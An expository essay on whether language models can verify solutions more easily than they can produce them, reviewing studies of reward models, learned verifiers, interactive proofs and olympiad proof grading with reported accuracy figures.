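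The researchers used Pythia-1B, a small open language model, and graphs with ten vertices. They built each graph by starting with one Hamiltonian cycle and adding each other possible edge with a probability of 20%. They trained the models on 1,000 examples and tested them on 200, each pairing a correct tour with a wrong one. On the test graphs, the explicit models scored the correct tour higher in 98.0% of pairs and the implicit models in 99.3%. When the implicit models had to write a tour for each of the 1,200 graphs, none was correct. Graphs with eight or twelve vertices gave similar results.

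This is good evidence that a model can learn to judge solutions without learning to produce them, but weaker evidence that the model checks the whole tour. Razin and colleagues describe the wrong tours only as orderings of the vertices that do not form a Hamiltonian cycle. They don't explain how they chose these orderings, or report a separate test on near misses, such as tours with a single missing edge.

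Suppose the wrong tours were random orderings. An average graph in the experiment has 17 of the 45 possible edges, so a random tour would lack about six of the ten it needs. A verifier that checked only four steps of each tour, and guessed when both tours passed, would rank about 99% of the pairs correctly. If every wrong tour lacked just one edge, the same verifier would rank only 70% of the pairs correctly.

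Ranking pairs is also easier than finding one correct solution in a large pool. On average, a verifier that ranks 99.3% of pairs correctly would place about 13 of 1,858 wrong solutions above the correct one. In the trigonometric example, the process reward model placed no wrong solutions above the correct one.

### Possible is not the same as reliable

Theorem 1 shows that a verifier of this kind can exist. In the proof, Razin and colleagues directly raise the probabilities of the correct responses, which requires knowing which ones are correct. In training, a model has to infer this from examples, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will succeed, or that a verifier trained on one kind of problem will work on another.

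In another experiment, the researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer replies that agree with a statement over replies that disagree, using four phrasings of each. Both kinds of model ranked the original phrasings perfectly. On new phrasings with the same meaning, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only 2% correctly. Razin and colleagues attribute this failure to the implicit models' dependence on particular words. An explicit model's score depends on its internal representation of the reply, which tends to be similar for sentences with similar meanings.

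Explicit models have trouble too when the subject changes. The researchers trained six small language models as reward models on 1,000 pairs of mathematical solutions, and got these average accuracies:

| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Same mathematics dataset | 97% | 97% |
| Another mathematics dataset | 99% | 52% |
| Programming | 60% | 74% |

Guessing would give 50%. The two kinds did equally well on familiar material, so a developer who tested them only on that material would not have found either weakness.

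### Claims without an easy check

A claim that a graph has no Hamiltonian cycle can be hard to check because there is no tour to inspect. Sometimes there is a short proof. For example, if a vertex has only one edge, no round trip can pass through it. But nobody knows a kind of proof that is short for every such graph, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, so the checker may have to repeat the search. The claim that x⁴ + 4 cannot be factored was also a claim that something does not exist, and so is the claim that a program has no bugs.

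Claims about infinitely many cases raise a similar difficulty. In *claude cycles*, Donald Knuth discusses how to split a graph with m³ vertices into three Hamiltonian cycles. His friend Filip Stappers found solutions for every m from 4 to 16, and a program can check even the largest of these by following about 12,000 steps. Knuth judged that these solutions made it highly likely that solutions exist for every m above 2, but no number of examples could prove it. A proof requires a general argument, which somebody then has to read and judge.

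To claim that a solution is optimal is to claim that no better one exists. Adding up the length of a tour is easy, but to confirm that the tour is the shortest, a checker must rule out every shorter one. Some optimality claims have short certificates. To verify that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, a checker can confirm that 21 divides both numbers and that 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. Any number that divides both must also divide 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21.

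Even when no short certificate for a claim is known, a verifier can sometimes check the claim by questioning a prover. One example is the claim that two graphs differ, meaning that no relabeling of the vertices turns one into the other. With 20 vertices, there are about 2 × 10^18 relabelings to rule out. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses a protocol that avoids this search. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it was. A sufficiently powerful prover can always tell if the graphs differ. Otherwise it can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

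This is an interactive proof. *State of the Art Report* (2023) credits Shamir with the 1992 proof that such protocols exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. One such problem is determining that a graph has no Hamiltonian cycle. However, the prover may need unlimited computing power, and the theory assumes a verifier that executes every check exactly, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. The reward models in the selection experiments score a finished solution without querying the generator.

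Gaps in a proof can shift the work of solving onto the checker. If the trigonometric solution were only one line, "the expression simplifies to −√3", a calculator would support the answer, but a reader would have to find the identities to know whether it is exactly right. Every written proof leaves something out, and what a checker can fill in depends on how much the checker knows. A formal proof checker avoids this problem by requiring the author to supply enough detail to verify every step mechanically.

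For some tasks, such as writing an essay, people don't agree on what a good solution is, so even careful checking can't settle whether a solution is good. Researchers in AI alignment dispute whether evaluation is easier than generation in their own field.

### Wei's five properties

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that matter. People agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a system can check many at once, the verdict closely tracks true quality (he calls this low noise), and solutions can be ranked by degree. Applied to the cases above, the list gives roughly this picture:

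| Claim | Agreed standard | Fast, and many at once | Low noise | Ranking by degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This tour is a Hamiltonian cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by missing edges |
| This graph has no Hamiltonian cycle | Yes | Not in general | Yes, if the check is complete | No |
| This tour is the shortest | Yes | Not in general | Yes, if the check is complete | Only by length |
| This written proof is valid | Mostly | Only if the steps are small | Depends on the checker | Partly |
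| This essay is good | No | No | No | Partly |

Wei gives examples where checking is no easier than solving. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is healthy.

One of Wei's positive examples is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates and tests many candidate solutions to problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons. He writes that this problem has all five properties. That is true of finding a smaller hexagon than the current record, since a program can measure each proposal, but the program can't confirm that no smaller hexagon exists.

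He also recommends making tasks easier to check by preparing an answer key or a set of tests. A problem nobody has solved has no answer key, and some wrong programs pass even large test suites. As evidence for his law, he observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he notes that benchmarks that are hard to verify tend not to become popular, which leaves few cases that could count against the law.

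A reward model can make almost any task appear to have three of the five properties. It can score a diet in a second, score thousands in parallel, and rank them by scores with several decimal places. But it can't create an agreed standard or guarantee low noise.

### What theory guarantees for learned verifiers

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, calculate how many examples it takes to learn a verifier that judges solutions step by step. In the basic version, the learner chooses from a fixed set of candidate rules, one of which is assumed to be perfect. The training examples are random solutions, each labeled with its first faulty step if it has one. The learner can pick any rule that fits them all. A sufficient number of examples is

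(ln K + ln(1/q)) / ε,

where K is the number of candidate rules, ε the error rate one is willing to accept, and q the chance that an unlucky sample leads to a worse rule. With a million rules, an error rate of 1% and a q of 5%, about 1,700 examples are enough. For real networks, this formula is of little use. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that the formula calls for about a trillion examples.

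The error rate is also an average over solutions like those in training, so it can hide poor performance on hard problems. Balcan and colleagues also point out that a generator that is told which step the verifier rejected can change that step and try again until a solution passes. Its revised solutions may no longer resemble the training examples, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

They therefore define a "trustable" verifier, which on most new problems must reject every faulty solution, however the generator arrived at it. To learn one, they assume a finite set of possible steps and a gold-standard reasoner that supplies all the correct solutions to each training problem. They create the wrong examples by departing from these solutions at every step in every possible way. Under these assumptions, the formula above still holds, but it now counts problems. However, a valid solution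 that the gold-standard reasoner would not have produced counts as wrong.

Hard problems may have too many correct solutions to list. If the learner sees just one random correct solution per problem, Balcan and colleagues' method keeps every rule that accepts all the training solutions, and accepts a new solution only if all the remaining rules do. This verifier never accepts a faulty solution, because the perfect rule is always among those that remain. But it needs far more data, and by their bound, with a million rules, it takes roughly 700 million examples to accept at least 90% of correct solutions on 99% of problems.

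The guarantee that the verifier will accept correct solutions covers only problems drawn from the same source as the training problems. On harder problems, the verifier could reject every solution without violating the theorem. Training it on open problems is impossible because that would require correct solutions to them. The theory can guarantee a perfect true negative rate on unfamiliar problems only by guaranteeing nothing about the true positive rate.

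Balcan and colleagues also identify a case where learning to check amounts to learning to solve. Suppose each problem has one gold-standard solution and the verifier rejects the first step that departs from it. A generator can then find each step in turn by trying possible steps until the verifier accepts one. With 1,000 possible steps and a solution of 25 lines, this takes at most 25,000 checks, compared with 10^75 possible sequences. Such a verifier has to reject even valid steps that aren't in the gold-standard solution, such as writing 20° as twice 10° in the trigonometric problem, which is true but doesn't help solve it. An ordinary verifier can accept that step, so it doesn't need to be able to find the solution.

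Another approach is to train the generator to prove its answers to a fixed verification algorithm. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) does this with interactive proofs. The algorithm must be sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a wrong answer except with a small probability. Users can then trust an answer that passes, even if the model is often wrong on similar questions. The model must learn to produce correct, convincing proofs on most inputs from a given source, and the training method provably converges under certain assumptions.

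Amit and colleagues trained a small model in this way to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers correct. Here the verifier can be a few lines of arithmetic, like the check on 21 above. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that this approach relies on hand-crafted verifiers. Nobody knows how to write one for ordinary mathematical prose, so researchers train verifiers and have to measure how often they are wrong.

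## How accurate verifiers are on problems they cannot solve

Zhou and colleagues had 15 language models judge one another's solutions. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model both generated and verified solutions, so the researchers could compare how well it judged solutions with how well it solved the same problems.

The study used 2,347 mathematics problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level, 1,196 multiple-choice questions on college-level knowledge, and 901 problems on reasoning in ordinary language. It measured each problem's difficulty by the average pass rate across the generators. All the verifiers were generative and judged each solution correct or incorrect.

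### Correct solutions that verifiers reject

The researchers sorted the problems into quarters by difficulty. The verifiers accepted a smaller share of correct solutions as the problems got harder, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend. On mathematics, acceptance of correct solutions also fell with a 235-billion-parameter verifier and with two other sets of instructions. It fell too when the researchers estimated difficulty from how much eight answers by a small model disagreed. This estimate needs no answer key, so it would work on unsolved problems.

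They attribute this to verifiers often solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. One of their examples uses the problem about Alice's and Bob's bags of coloured balls, on which OpenAI's process reward model accepted a wrong solution. This time, a 3-billion-parameter generator had found the correct answer, 1/3. GPT-4o's critique correctly counted six balls that Bob can return and two that make the bags match, which gives 2/6, or 1/3. But it then counted only one particular ball as a match, gave the probability as 1/5 (one ball in six would be 1/6), and rejected the solution.

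To find out how common this is, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini the correct answers and had it read samples of GPT-4o's critiques of correct solutions. On hard problems, GPT-4o made a mistake in its own attempt at the problem in 39.1% of the false rejections.

The other rejections, about 61%, involved no such mistake, and some of them may have been justified. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was right, so rejecting a lucky guess counted as an error. Right answers with faulty reasoning are more common on hard problems, so the fall in acceptance may exaggerate how much worse verifiers become at recognising valid reasoning.

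Some official answers are also debatable. One question gives a few statements about mammals, including that platypuses are mammals, and asks whether it follows that platypuses are reptiles. The official answer is "uncertain", presumably because the statements don't say that a mammal can't be a reptile. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, rejected a solution with that answer on the grounds that the answer should be "no". When models' answers differ from the answer key, their pass rates fall, so questions like this one tend to end up among the hardest.

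Most of the 15 models give their verdict after a fairly short explanation. Zhou and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models in a mode that reasons at length first. As problems got harder, these models too accepted fewer correct solutions, but they also rejected fewer wrong ones. Both abilities seem to decline with difficulty in verifiers that reason at length, as most leading models now do.

### The limits of solving and comparing

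A verifier that only solves the problem and compares answers is easy to analyse. Suppose it finds the right answer with probability q. It accepts a correct solution only when its own answer is right, so its true positive rate is q. It accepts a wrong solution only when it has made the same mistake. If it never makes the same mistake as the generator, its true negative rate is 100%, and

balanced accuracy = (1 + q) / 2.

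On a problem it can't solve, q is zero. The verifier then rejects every solution, and its balanced accuracy is 50%.

A verifier can do even worse on multiple-choice questions, because there are few wrong answers to choose from. If a question has k options, and the generator and verifier each pick at random, with equal probability, among the k − 1 wrong ones, they will pick the same one with probability 1 / (k − 1), and the verifier will accept the wrong solution.

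| Options | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | 0% | 89% | 44% |
| Unlimited | 0% | nearly 100% | nearly 50% |

Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracies below 50% on hard language-reasoning problems, many of which have three or four options, and they give this explanation. They found none that low on hard mathematics problems, which have open-ended answers, or on the knowledge questions, which have ten options.

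Across all difficulties, models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging solutions. The relationship was nearly linear for problems of medium difficulty, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, which the average generator solved 10% to 30% of the time, balanced accuracy rose with the verifier's solving ability and then levelled off near 0.65.

In the easier half of that range, Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40% of the problems and Qwen3-32B about 60%, and both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. By the formula above, solving each problem and comparing answers would give them up to 0.7 and 0.8. Models share some wrong answers, which would lower both figures. But there is no evidence in these scores that either model could check solutions much better than its own solving ability would allow, as the student can with the proof.

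Qwen3-32B could solve more than half of these "hard" problems. The plateau therefore shows that verifiers' judgments were already poor on problems that they solved about half the time. It does not measure how verifiers do on problems that they never solve.

According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) found that a judge's performance changes significantly depending on whether it can answer the question itself. *JudgeBench* (Tan et al., 2025) measured how well models pick the better of two responses, and found that this ability correlates with their ability to solve the same problems. Neither result shows that failing to solve a problem causes bad judgment, because the questions a model can't answer tend to be difficult for other reasons as well, such as a long chain of reasoning or ambiguous wording.

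### Better generators make mistakes that are harder to find

Zhou and colleagues found that the true negative rate depends mainly on which model wrote the solution. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, one of the strongest generators in the study. The researchers compared the generators on problems that each of them had got wrong at least once, so the gap isn't explained by stronger models failing only on harder problems.

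A drop of this size can make a verifier nearly useless. Suppose 30% of a generator's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts 90% of those. If its true negative rate is 68%, about 55% of the solutions it accepts are correct. If the rate is 17%, only about 32% are correct, hardly more than the 30% expected from picking a solution at random. At that rate, even a verifier that accepted every correct solution would raise the share only to 34%.

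Weak generators often make errors that are easy to detect. One problem is to find the probability that two people who each pick one of the first six primes get an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly wrote that the sum is odd if exactly one of them picks 2, but later counted that case among the even sums and concluded that an even sum was certain. The correct answer is 13/18. A verifier can detect the contradiction just by comparing the two passages, and Qwen2.5-72B rejected the solution.

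GPT-4.1-mini searched 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic calculation errors and missing answers, and found fewer of these flaws in solutions from stronger generators. Strong generators are more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there. To catch that mistake, a verifier has to notice the missing case, which brings it closer to solving the problem itself.

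Verification helped most with weak or medium-strength generators on problems of moderate difficulty. On 181 mathematics problems with an average pass rate of 70% to 80%, keeping only the solutions that GPT-4o accepted reduced Gemma2-9B's lag behind the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 to 2.5 percentage points. On the hardest problems, filtering raised the share of correct solutions by at most about 10 percentage points, and GPT-4o was only slightly better as a verifier than Qwen2.5-7B.

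### Checking one's own work

A model that checks its own solutions has to catch mistakes it has just made. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared how models check their own solutions with how they check those of other models, using 37 open models and nine sets of tasks, including mathematics, science questions and Sudoku. They call models related if they belong to the same family, such as Qwen3, and count the versions before and after fine-tuning as separate families.

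Their main measure is verifier gain, the precision of a verifier minus the accuracy of the generator. In the example above, Qwen2.5-72B's gain would be about 25 points on the weaker generator's solutions and 2 points on the stronger one's. A verifier that accepts everything has a gain of zero. The researchers checked the measure on 144 pairs of models by letting each generator make up to ten attempts, stopping when the verifier accepted a solution. The calculated gains predicted the actual improvements well.

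Gains were smallest when a model checked its own solutions, somewhat larger when it checked those of related models, and largest for unrelated models. Better solvers were also more likely to accept their own wrong solutions and those of related models, but slightly less likely to accept those of unrelated models. Lu and colleagues suggest that verifiers favour reasoning that resembles their own. They support this with their finding that models accepted each other's mistakes more often when their solutions were more similar.

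This comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the models being related from the effect of their strength. A model that checks itself is checking a generator exactly as strong as it is, whereas a strong model that checks unrelated ones is checking many weaker generators, whose mistakes are easier to find and whose low accuracy leaves more room for improvement. Similarity may also partly reflect strength, since two good solvers will often write much the same solution. The difference therefore shouldn't all be attributed to bias, though a bias in this direction is plausible.

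The most recent models gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions. One likely reason is that they already check their work while solving, so the mistakes that remain are ones they tend to miss. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". They found them in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

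Gains also varied by task. They were higher for mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions) than for questions that depend on knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

Matrix multiplication also had low gains. There is a well-known shortcut for checking it, although Lu and colleagues write that there is none. To test whether A times B equals C, a checker can pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. Repeating the test a few times with new random vectors makes it very unlikely that a wrong product will pass. The low gains suggest that the models didn't use this method, so a learned verifier may not use an easy check even when one exists.

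### Olympiad proofs

A proof usually has no final answer for a verifier to compare with its own. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures how well verifiers judge such work. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 recent competition problems, most of them open-ended. Human experts spent over 500 hours grading 200 of these solutions, with the official solutions at hand. They marked 1,080 of the 1,860 steps (58%) as correct. A step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as wrong even if its own logic was sound.

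The researchers then tested 29 verifiers. The last column of this table combines the other two, weighted by the numbers of correct and wrong steps:

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 63% |
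| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% | 61% |
| Accepting every step | 100% | 0% | 58% |

The weaker verifiers accepted almost everything. Pandit and colleagues note that the ranking roughly follows the models' ability to solve hard problems, and suggest that a model may need some ability to solve problems before it can check solutions.

This is the opposite of the failure on hard final-answer problems, where verifiers rejected correct solutions. The difference probably comes from whether the problem asks for a final answer or a proof. If a verifier gets a different final answer from the solution, it has a reason to reject the solution, even if its own answer is wrong. It has no such answer to compare when it can't follow a proof, and a strong model's proof contains few obvious mistakes. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality for a single input and then treated it as true for all inputs. Seed-OSS-36B,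 an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step without mentioning that the general claim was unproven.

Process reward models did badly as well. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted 90% of correct steps but rejected only 22% of wrong ones. When the task was to find the first mistake, its score fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench, the easier collection by Zheng and colleagues, to 37.3 on these problems. (The score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on flawed and flawless solutions, so a verifier needs both to do well.)

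GPT-5 did much better at judging whether a whole solution was correct. The reported percentages imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were entirely correct. GPT-5 accepted 36 of these and 10 of the 158 flawed ones, so 78% of the solutions it accepted were correct. But it didn't always reject a flawed solution for the right reason. Its step-by-step verdicts rejected 148 flawed solutions but correctly located the first mistake in only about 107 of them.

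### Is verifying easier than solving?

Pandit and colleagues conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving. They had each of the three generators check its own solutions. For each solution, the share of steps on which the model's verdict agreed with the experts was usually higher than the share of steps that were correct (the solve rate).

However, a verifier can match the solve rate without checking anything. If it accepts every step, it agrees with the experts only on the correct steps, so in a solution with seven correct steps out of ten, its agreement is 70%, the same as the solve rate. To exceed that, it only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones. Llama-3.3-70B's agreement over all 200 solutions was about 61%, above the overall solve rate of 58%, even though it accepted nine out of ten wrong steps.

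The solve rate also overstates how often models solve problems, because a proof with one fatal gap can consist mostly of correct steps. Claude Sonnet 4 got over half of its steps right but produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. Checking a single step isn't comparable to solving a whole problem, so comparing the two percentages can't show which task is harder.

A better test of the claim would measure how often a model rejects its own failed proofs while still accepting its successful ones. The results on this are mixed. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both rejected many wrong steps, but both were least successful with Gemini's solutions. Gemini may therefore miss its own mistakes more because they are hard to catch than because they are its own, since GPT-5 also had more trouble with them. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted most steps regardless of their source.

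### How much better instructions can help

Naik and colleagues are more optimistic about small verifiers. In their tests, average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were also up to about 25% less consistent in their verdicts when asked about the same proof three times.

The researchers read the smaller models' critiques and found two common ways the models accepted flawed proofs. Sometimes a model repeated the faulty argument and endorsed it. At other times it came across a gap, filled it in itself, and passed the proof as if the missing argument had been there. A model that can fill the gap evidently has some of the mathematical ability it needs, but it has used that ability to repair the proof rather than check it.

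One remedy uses this habit by asking the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair required any substantial change. Other prompts ask it to look for counterexamples to each lemma, or to check whether each conclusion follows from its premises. With 12 such prompts, gpt-oss-120B found the actual mistake in 137 of 140 flawed proofs under at least one prompt. It found no more than 108 under any single prompt.

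Some of the 12 prompts also rejected over a third of correct proofs, so finding a mistake with just one of them is not the same as verifying. The researchers therefore built a second set of prompts, called the model 12 times, and accepted a proof only if at least eight of the calls accepted it. On one of the three collections, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, similar to that of the frontier models.

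Repeating the best single prompt 12 times worked less well, since a model tends to make the same mistake each time. Similarly, Pandit and colleagues found that a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts from gpt-oss-20B barely improved on a single verdict. Letting the model reason for longer helped much more.

Naik and colleagues conclude that the smaller models have the mathematical ability but cannot reliably access it. This fits the results, but they did not measure whether each model could solve the problems whose proofs it judged. Even with the 12 calls, gpt-oss-120B accepted 14% of the flawed proofs in the largest collection and rejected 14% of the correct ones. At those error rates, if only 1% of proofs were correct, about 6% of the proofs it accepted would be correct.

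### Facts that a model can recognise but not recall

The generation-verification gap originally measured the improvement a model gets from filtering its solutions with a verifier, usually the same model. Lu and colleagues attribute this definition to Song and colleagues, who found that the gap grew with pre-training compute and that models could improve themselves on Sudoku but not on factual recall. Recent reasoning models gain almost nothing from such filtering, which suggests that the gap stops growing once models learn to check their work as they go.

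Facts are a more complicated case. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, for example that "Hoibalbali" cures a disease called "Blue Striped Axzazari". They then asked the models to name the cure and to say whether a proposed cure was right. Because the facts were invented, the researchers knew exactly how often each model had seen them.

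The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. At some points in training, they judged answers with well above chance accuracy but could hardly ever name the cure themselves. More training usually closed this gap. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to name the answer collapsed, while their ability to recognise it declined more slowly.

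Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor recognise the answer for events with little coverage. With more coverage they could recognise it but not recall it, and with still more they could do both.

So a model can recognise answers it can't produce, but here it does so from memory. This strengthens the doubt about the trigonometric problem, since memory may have helped the reward model even though the generator's pass rate was low. An answer to an open problem can't have been in the training data, so a verifier would get no such help.

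The gap can also reverse, with models better at answering than at checking. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answers to factual questions and trained models on the new versions, the models gave the new answers. But when asked to verify, they accepted both the old and new answers, because nothing in their training indicated that the old ones were now wrong.

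## Training a verifier where no correct answers are known

A learned verifier learns from labeled solutions, and the problems that matter most here have hardly any. If nobody has solved a problem, there is no answer key for labeling attempts. Nearly all the attempts will also be wrong, so even perfect labels would give the verifier few examples of correct solutions.

Labels become unreliable on hard problems even when people can still solve them. When Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench, a collection of solutions with the first mistake marked, they gave each solution to three annotators and added up to two more if the three disagreed. Among the flawed solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed on 67% for grade-school problems but only 48% for the hardest olympiad problems. They discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three annotators agreed, even though they could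 consult reference solutions.

A developer can either train the verifier on easier problems, hoping its ability carries over to harder ones, or have models produce the missing labels.

### From easy problems to hard ones

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether the ability carries over from easy problems to hard ones. It used the MATH dataset, which sorts competition problems into five levels of difficulty. The researchers trained generators and reward models on the solutions to the easy problems, levels 1 to 3, starting from Llemma, an open mathematical language model with 7 or 34 billion parameters. For the hard problems, levels 4 and 5, they used only the questions, to imitate a situation in which some problems have known solutions and others, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, do not.

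The reward models did best with weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. In one level-5 problem, a robot travels 1 kilometer in 2.5 hours and crosses a hallway at the same speed in 90 seconds. The correct length of the hallway is 10 meters, but 139 of the generator's solutions gave 36 and only 99 gave 10. A typical wrong solution set 1/2.5 equal to x/90, which mixes kilometers per hour with meters per second. The scores added up to 11.3 for the solutions that gave 36 and 23.7 for the correct ones, so the weighted vote chose 10.

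The 34-billion-parameter system answered 52.5% of 500 test problems correctly, using 1,024 solutions per problem. Majority voting among 256 solutions reached 46.0% with a generator trained on easy problems and 46.4% with one trained on all levels. The numbers of solutions differ, but votes beyond 256 usually add little. Sun and colleagues report that the system's advantage over majority voting was larger on the hard levels, and conclude that evaluators transfer from easy to hard problems better than generators do.

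Their explanation is that a hard solution consists of steps that can be checked one at a time, and many of those steps are no harder than the steps of an easy solution. As in the trigonometric example, the verifier doesn't have to work out which steps to take. This explanation seems to apply even to outcome reward models, whose predictions on MATH agreed better with step-based judgments than with the final-answer labels they had trained on. Uesato and colleagues had found the same on grade-school problems.

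The results by subject fit this account. Transfer was best in algebra and precalculus, where each line usually follows from the one before, and worst in counting and probability. The problem about two bags of balls, where OpenAI's process reward model made its mistake, is also a counting and probability problem.

Weighted voting, however, needs the correct answer to come up fairly often. In the hallway problem, the correct answer came up 99 times, and an average score of 0.24 per correct solution was enough for it to win. If the correct answer appears once in a thousand attempts, the verifier has to score that solution above all the others, as in best-of-N. In this study, best-of-N did worse than weighted voting and about as well as a majority vote.

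### How much the generator learned

Sun and colleagues also used the process reward models to train 7-billion-parameter generators by reinforcement learning. They ran the experiment on two sets of training data, one with step labels from humans (A) and one with labels from rollouts (B). The table gives accuracy in percent for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method.

| Source of reward | Easy (A) | Hard (A) | Easy (B) | Hard (B) |
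|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 28.2 | 12.2 | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| Known answers to easy problems | 42.0 | 14.1 | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| Known answers to all problems | 42.0 | 10.7 | 50.8 | 13.4 |
| Easy answers, plus the reward model on all problems | 45.4 | 14.9 | 53.8 | 16.0 |

The reward model, which had learned only from easy problems, guided training on hard problems better than the correct answers to those problems did. The result is striking but rests on small numbers. The percentages imply that the test had 262 hard problems. Reinforcement learning with the reward model raised the number solved from 32 to 39 in one experiment and from 39 to 42 in the other. In each experiment, that was two more than using only the known answers to easy problems achieved.

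The result also depends on the training method. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse solutions, a generator trained on easy problems with the reward model's help scored 16.0% on the hard ones. Adding the hard problems to training, with only the reward model to score their solutions, lowered this to 10.7%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a verifier can help choose among solutions to somewhat harder problems, but weak evidence that a generator can learn to solve them from the verifier's scores.

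A similar test in programming used a verifier trained on introductory tasks. Among tasks where at least one of the 34-billion-parameter model's 16 programs was correct, the verifier picked a correct one for 32 of 55 interview-level tasks and 3 of 8 competition tasks. With the smaller model's programs, it did so for about half the tasks at both levels. Its ability carried over to harder tasks, but eight competition tasks are too few to show whether it weakened as difficulty increased.

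The "hard" problems in this study were also far from unsolved. The generators' results suggest that there was no real boundary between levels 3 and 4. On the hard problems, a 7-billion-parameter generator scored 12.2% when fine-tuned on easy solutions, 13.0% when fine-tuned on hard solutions, and 9.9% when fine-tuned on both. Withholding the hard solutions made little difference to the generator, so it is less surprising that a verifier could work without them. Within about a year, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open model the same size as the smaller Llemma, could answer 84% of the same 500 problems in one attempt.

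### Step checking at olympiad level

ProcessBench covers a wider range of difficulty, from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to two olympiad-level sets, and its results are less favourable. Each score again combines how often a verifier locates the first mistake in flawed solutions with how often it accepts flawless ones. The table includes results from Zheng and colleagues and later results from *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) for a 72-billion-parameter PRM and a system named MATH-VF.

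| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| PRM with human labels, 7B | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |
| MATH-VF | 77.2 | 73.4 | 76.1 | 69.5 |

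All of these models do worse on Omni-MATH than on grade-school problems, but some decline much more than others. Math-Shepherd was trained on rollout labels, in which Zheng and colleagues see two weaknesses. The labels depend on the generator that completes the solutions, so they may not suit solutions by other models. They also become less accurate on hard problems, where a right answer more often follows a wrong step. Zheng and colleagues trained another PRM on human step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues, and it kept far more of its ability outside its training material.

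Even that PRM was much worse at finding mistakes on the harder problems. It located the first mistake in 53% of flawed grade-school solutions but only 30% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions, while the share of flawless solutions it correctly accepted fell only from 95% to 86%. Part of the drop comes from the task itself, since flawed Omni-MATH solutions have more steps to check, averaging 8.6 compared with 5.3 for grade-school problems. But a verifier that accepts most solutions it cannot assess is a poor filter when the generator is nearly always wrong.

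This is consistent with the weighted voting results. A verifier can miss most mistakes and still improve a vote if it gives correct solutions higher scores on average.

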